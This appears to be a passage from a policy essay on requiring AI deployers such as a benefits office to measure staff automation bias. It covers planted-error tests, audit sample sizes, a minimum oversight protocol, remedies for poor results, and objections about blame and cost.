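### Who should measure, and how often

Both providers and deployers should measure calibration, because each controls some of the causes of automation bias. Before sale, the provider should test whether trained users can spot typical errors using the information on the screen. The deployer should then test its own staff during real work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats a human approval step as unproven until the team that uses it has tested it.

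Comparing the provider's test results with the office's helps to locate a fault. If users catch 80% of errors in the provider's test and 45% of similar errors at the office, the likely causes are workload, training or local rules. If they catch 45% in both, the office should ask the provider to change the interface, and the purchase contract should set out what happens in that case. The contract should also specify who can pause the system and how quickly, as the law firm DLA Piper recommends in *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026).

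*Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* calls for continuous assessment of whether human control works. Continuous scoring of individuals may be unlawful, but an office can follow team figures every month and run a full test once a year. It should repeat the test sooner after any of these events:

- The provider changes the AI in a way that could alter its errors.
- Many experienced staff leave, or the workload rises sharply.
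- A serious mistake gets through, or successful appeals cluster around one type of claim.
- The override rate moves by more than chance would explain. With a usual 800 overrides in 10,000 claims, that means a month with fewer than about 720 or more than about 880.

### Duties for small organisations

A small office needs almost as large a sample as a big one to estimate a detection rate with the same precision. Re-reviewing 1,400 claims at 20 minutes each takes about 467 hours. That is 2% of a year's casework time for an office with 20 caseworkers but 39% for an office with one.

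Small deployers could pool their results through the provider or a trade association. The pooled figure would show whether the system is hard to oversee, though not whether one particular clinic oversees it badly. For that, a clinic could run a much smaller test whose only aim is to reveal a serious weakness. Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many random audits are needed to find at least one failure, and the same formula works for planted errors:

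*n* = ln(1 − *P*)/ln(1 − *r*)

Here *r* is the share of errors that staff miss and *P* is the desired chance of seeing at least one miss. If staff miss 25% of dangerous errors, planting nine gives a better than 90% chance of seeing at least one miss. A test with no misses is weaker evidence, because staff who miss 10% would still catch all nine about 39% of the time.

The possible harm should decide whether a deployer has to test, and the deployer's size should decide how it tests. A small clinic that uses AI to read cancer scans can do more harm with one missed error than a large shop can with a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours.

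### What must follow a bad result

A duty to report achieves little if nobody has to act on the report. The right response depends on the cause.

| What the office finds | Response |
|---|---|
| Staff miss errors that the file clearly reveals, and overestimate the AI's accuracy | Training with the AI's real mistakes |
| Even experts miss the errors, because the screen hides the evidence | Redesign by the provider |
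| Staff catch fewer errors late in a shift or when queues grow | Lower workload, breaks or rotation |
| Staff decide better alone than with the AI | Withdraw the AI, at least for those cases |
| The AI alone does better than staff with the AI, even after other remedies | Limit or withdraw the human check |

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests that when someone misses a planted error, they could be given a break, a change of task or retraining. A break is a sensible response to one miss because it does no harm if the miss was bad luck. Larger changes should wait for the team's result.

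In the two-step example, the office would have made fewer mistakes if it had withdrawn the human check and followed the AI every time. It could keep the check only for self-employed claims, where the AI is weakest, if the evidence shows that staff help there. The law may require a person to be involved anyway, and claimants may want someone to hear their case. An office that drops routine checks should keep human appeals and random re-reviews, or it would have no way to notice if the AI got worse.

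Each response also needs an owner and a deadline. Bodkin and colleagues make a manager responsible for fixing minor gaps and an executive responsible after a failure, and they require auditors to verify the fix before the restrictions are lifted. After repeated failures, they require earlier releases to be withdrawn. In the benefits office, a second caseworker could check the riskiest claims until a new test with new planted errors shows an improvement.

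### A minimum protocol for a mid-sized deployer

The following would suit an office with 20 caseworkers and 10,000 claims a month.

| What the office does | What this guards against |
|---|---|
| Before launch, defines a wrong output and an override, decides which results will trigger which response, and reviews 400 unaided decisions | Convenient definitions chosen afterwards, and the lack of a baseline |
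| Logs every output and decision, including acceptances, and gives managers only team figures | Invisible over-reliance, and the use of small samples against individuals |
| Re-reviews 1,200 random acceptances and 200 random overrides a year | Errors that nobody noticed, and needless overrides |
| Plants 60 errors a year, in the AI's real mix, on dates an outsider chooses | Blind spots for serious errors too rare to appear in re-reviews, and preparation for the test |
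| Has staff decide 200 claims a year without the AI, with a check before the decisions take effect | Loss of skill |
| Asks staff twice a year how often the AI is right on each type of claim | False beliefs about where the AI is weak |
| Has an outside auditor repeat 100 re-reviews and inspect the raw log | Lenient reviewers and selective data |
| Reports both rates and the number of missed errors, with counts and the AI's version, to the board and supervisor | Results that nobody sees or acts on |

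The re-reviews would give the year's detection rate to within about 7 percentage points. Quarterly figures would be accurate only to within about 15 points, which is enough to detect a collapse but not a slow decline. The 200 unaided decisions would likewise reveal only a large loss of skill.

The yearly work comes to about 610 hours, allowing 20 minutes for each review and each planted error, plus the extra time for unaided decisions. Design and analysis might add 200 hours, which would bring the total to about 3.4% of the 24,000 hours that staff spend on claims. An office that cannot spare the time should keep the log and the re-reviews, which measure the AI's real errors, and cut the unaided decisions before it cuts the planted errors.

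*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that staff document their reasons for agreeing with the AI as well as for disagreeing. The duty could include this requirement for a few randomly chosen claims, which would remove some of the penalty on overriding the AI while adding little paperwork.

### Objections to a duty

Some critics think calibration is the wrong target. Benk and Sokol point out that accepting or rejecting advice is only one level of a decision. A person also has to choose how to decide and, before that, which goals and options matter. The AI may change the person's goals, which leaves no fixed standard for judging its advice. This suggests measuring the quality of the whole decision instead. They concede that this is difficult, because people tend to judge a decision by its outcome, however sound the process was.

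When decisions can be checked against a correct answer, their accuracy is worth measuring, but it does not show what staff are doing wrong. Staff who catch half of an AI system's errors can make as many wrong decisions as staff who accept all its outputs, if they also override enough correct ones. Only the detection rate and the false override rate distinguish the two groups. For decisions without an agreed answer, such as a long-term care plan, a duty should require organisations to review how staff reached the decision rather than invent an error rate.

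Green raises the related worry that effective oversight could legitimise a system nobody should use. Even if staff caught most false matches from a facial recognition system, the surveillance would still be objectionable. A good detection rate therefore cannot replace the earlier decision on whether to use the system.

Another fear is that measurement will shift blame to staff. After Detroit police wrongfully arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed poor investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. According to Green, the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A record of errors that staff missed could make such scapegoating easier.

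A duty to measure could also make it harder to blame staff, if the duty falls on the organisation. A department that had to test its detectives before adopting the system could not later claim that it expected them to catch the errors. Green would not let leaders blame staff for failing at a task that nobody had shown they could do. Bodkin and colleagues would keep audit results out of discipline and performance reviews. Staff should still answer for gross carelessness. Some accountability also seems useful, since Bodkin and colleagues cite experimental evidence that people who feel accountable check more and show less automation bias.

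The work involved is a fair objection for some deployers. Industry interviewees in *From Obligation to Specification* (2026) said they often handle AI Act work on a best-effort basis, between other deadlines. Langer and colleagues warn that uncertainty about compliance could discourage small businesses from using AI at all. For the benefits office, though, the protocol would quickly justify the effort. If acting on the results raised the detection rate from 50% to 55% with no more needless overrides, the office would prevent 480 wrong decisions a year. Each would take about 1.7 hours of work to prevent, not counting the remedy itself, and correcting a wrongly refused benefit on appeal can easily take longer. For a tool that sorts incoming post, where a mistake delays a letter by a day, the same protocol would be wasteful, and a written procedure with an occasional spot check should be enough.
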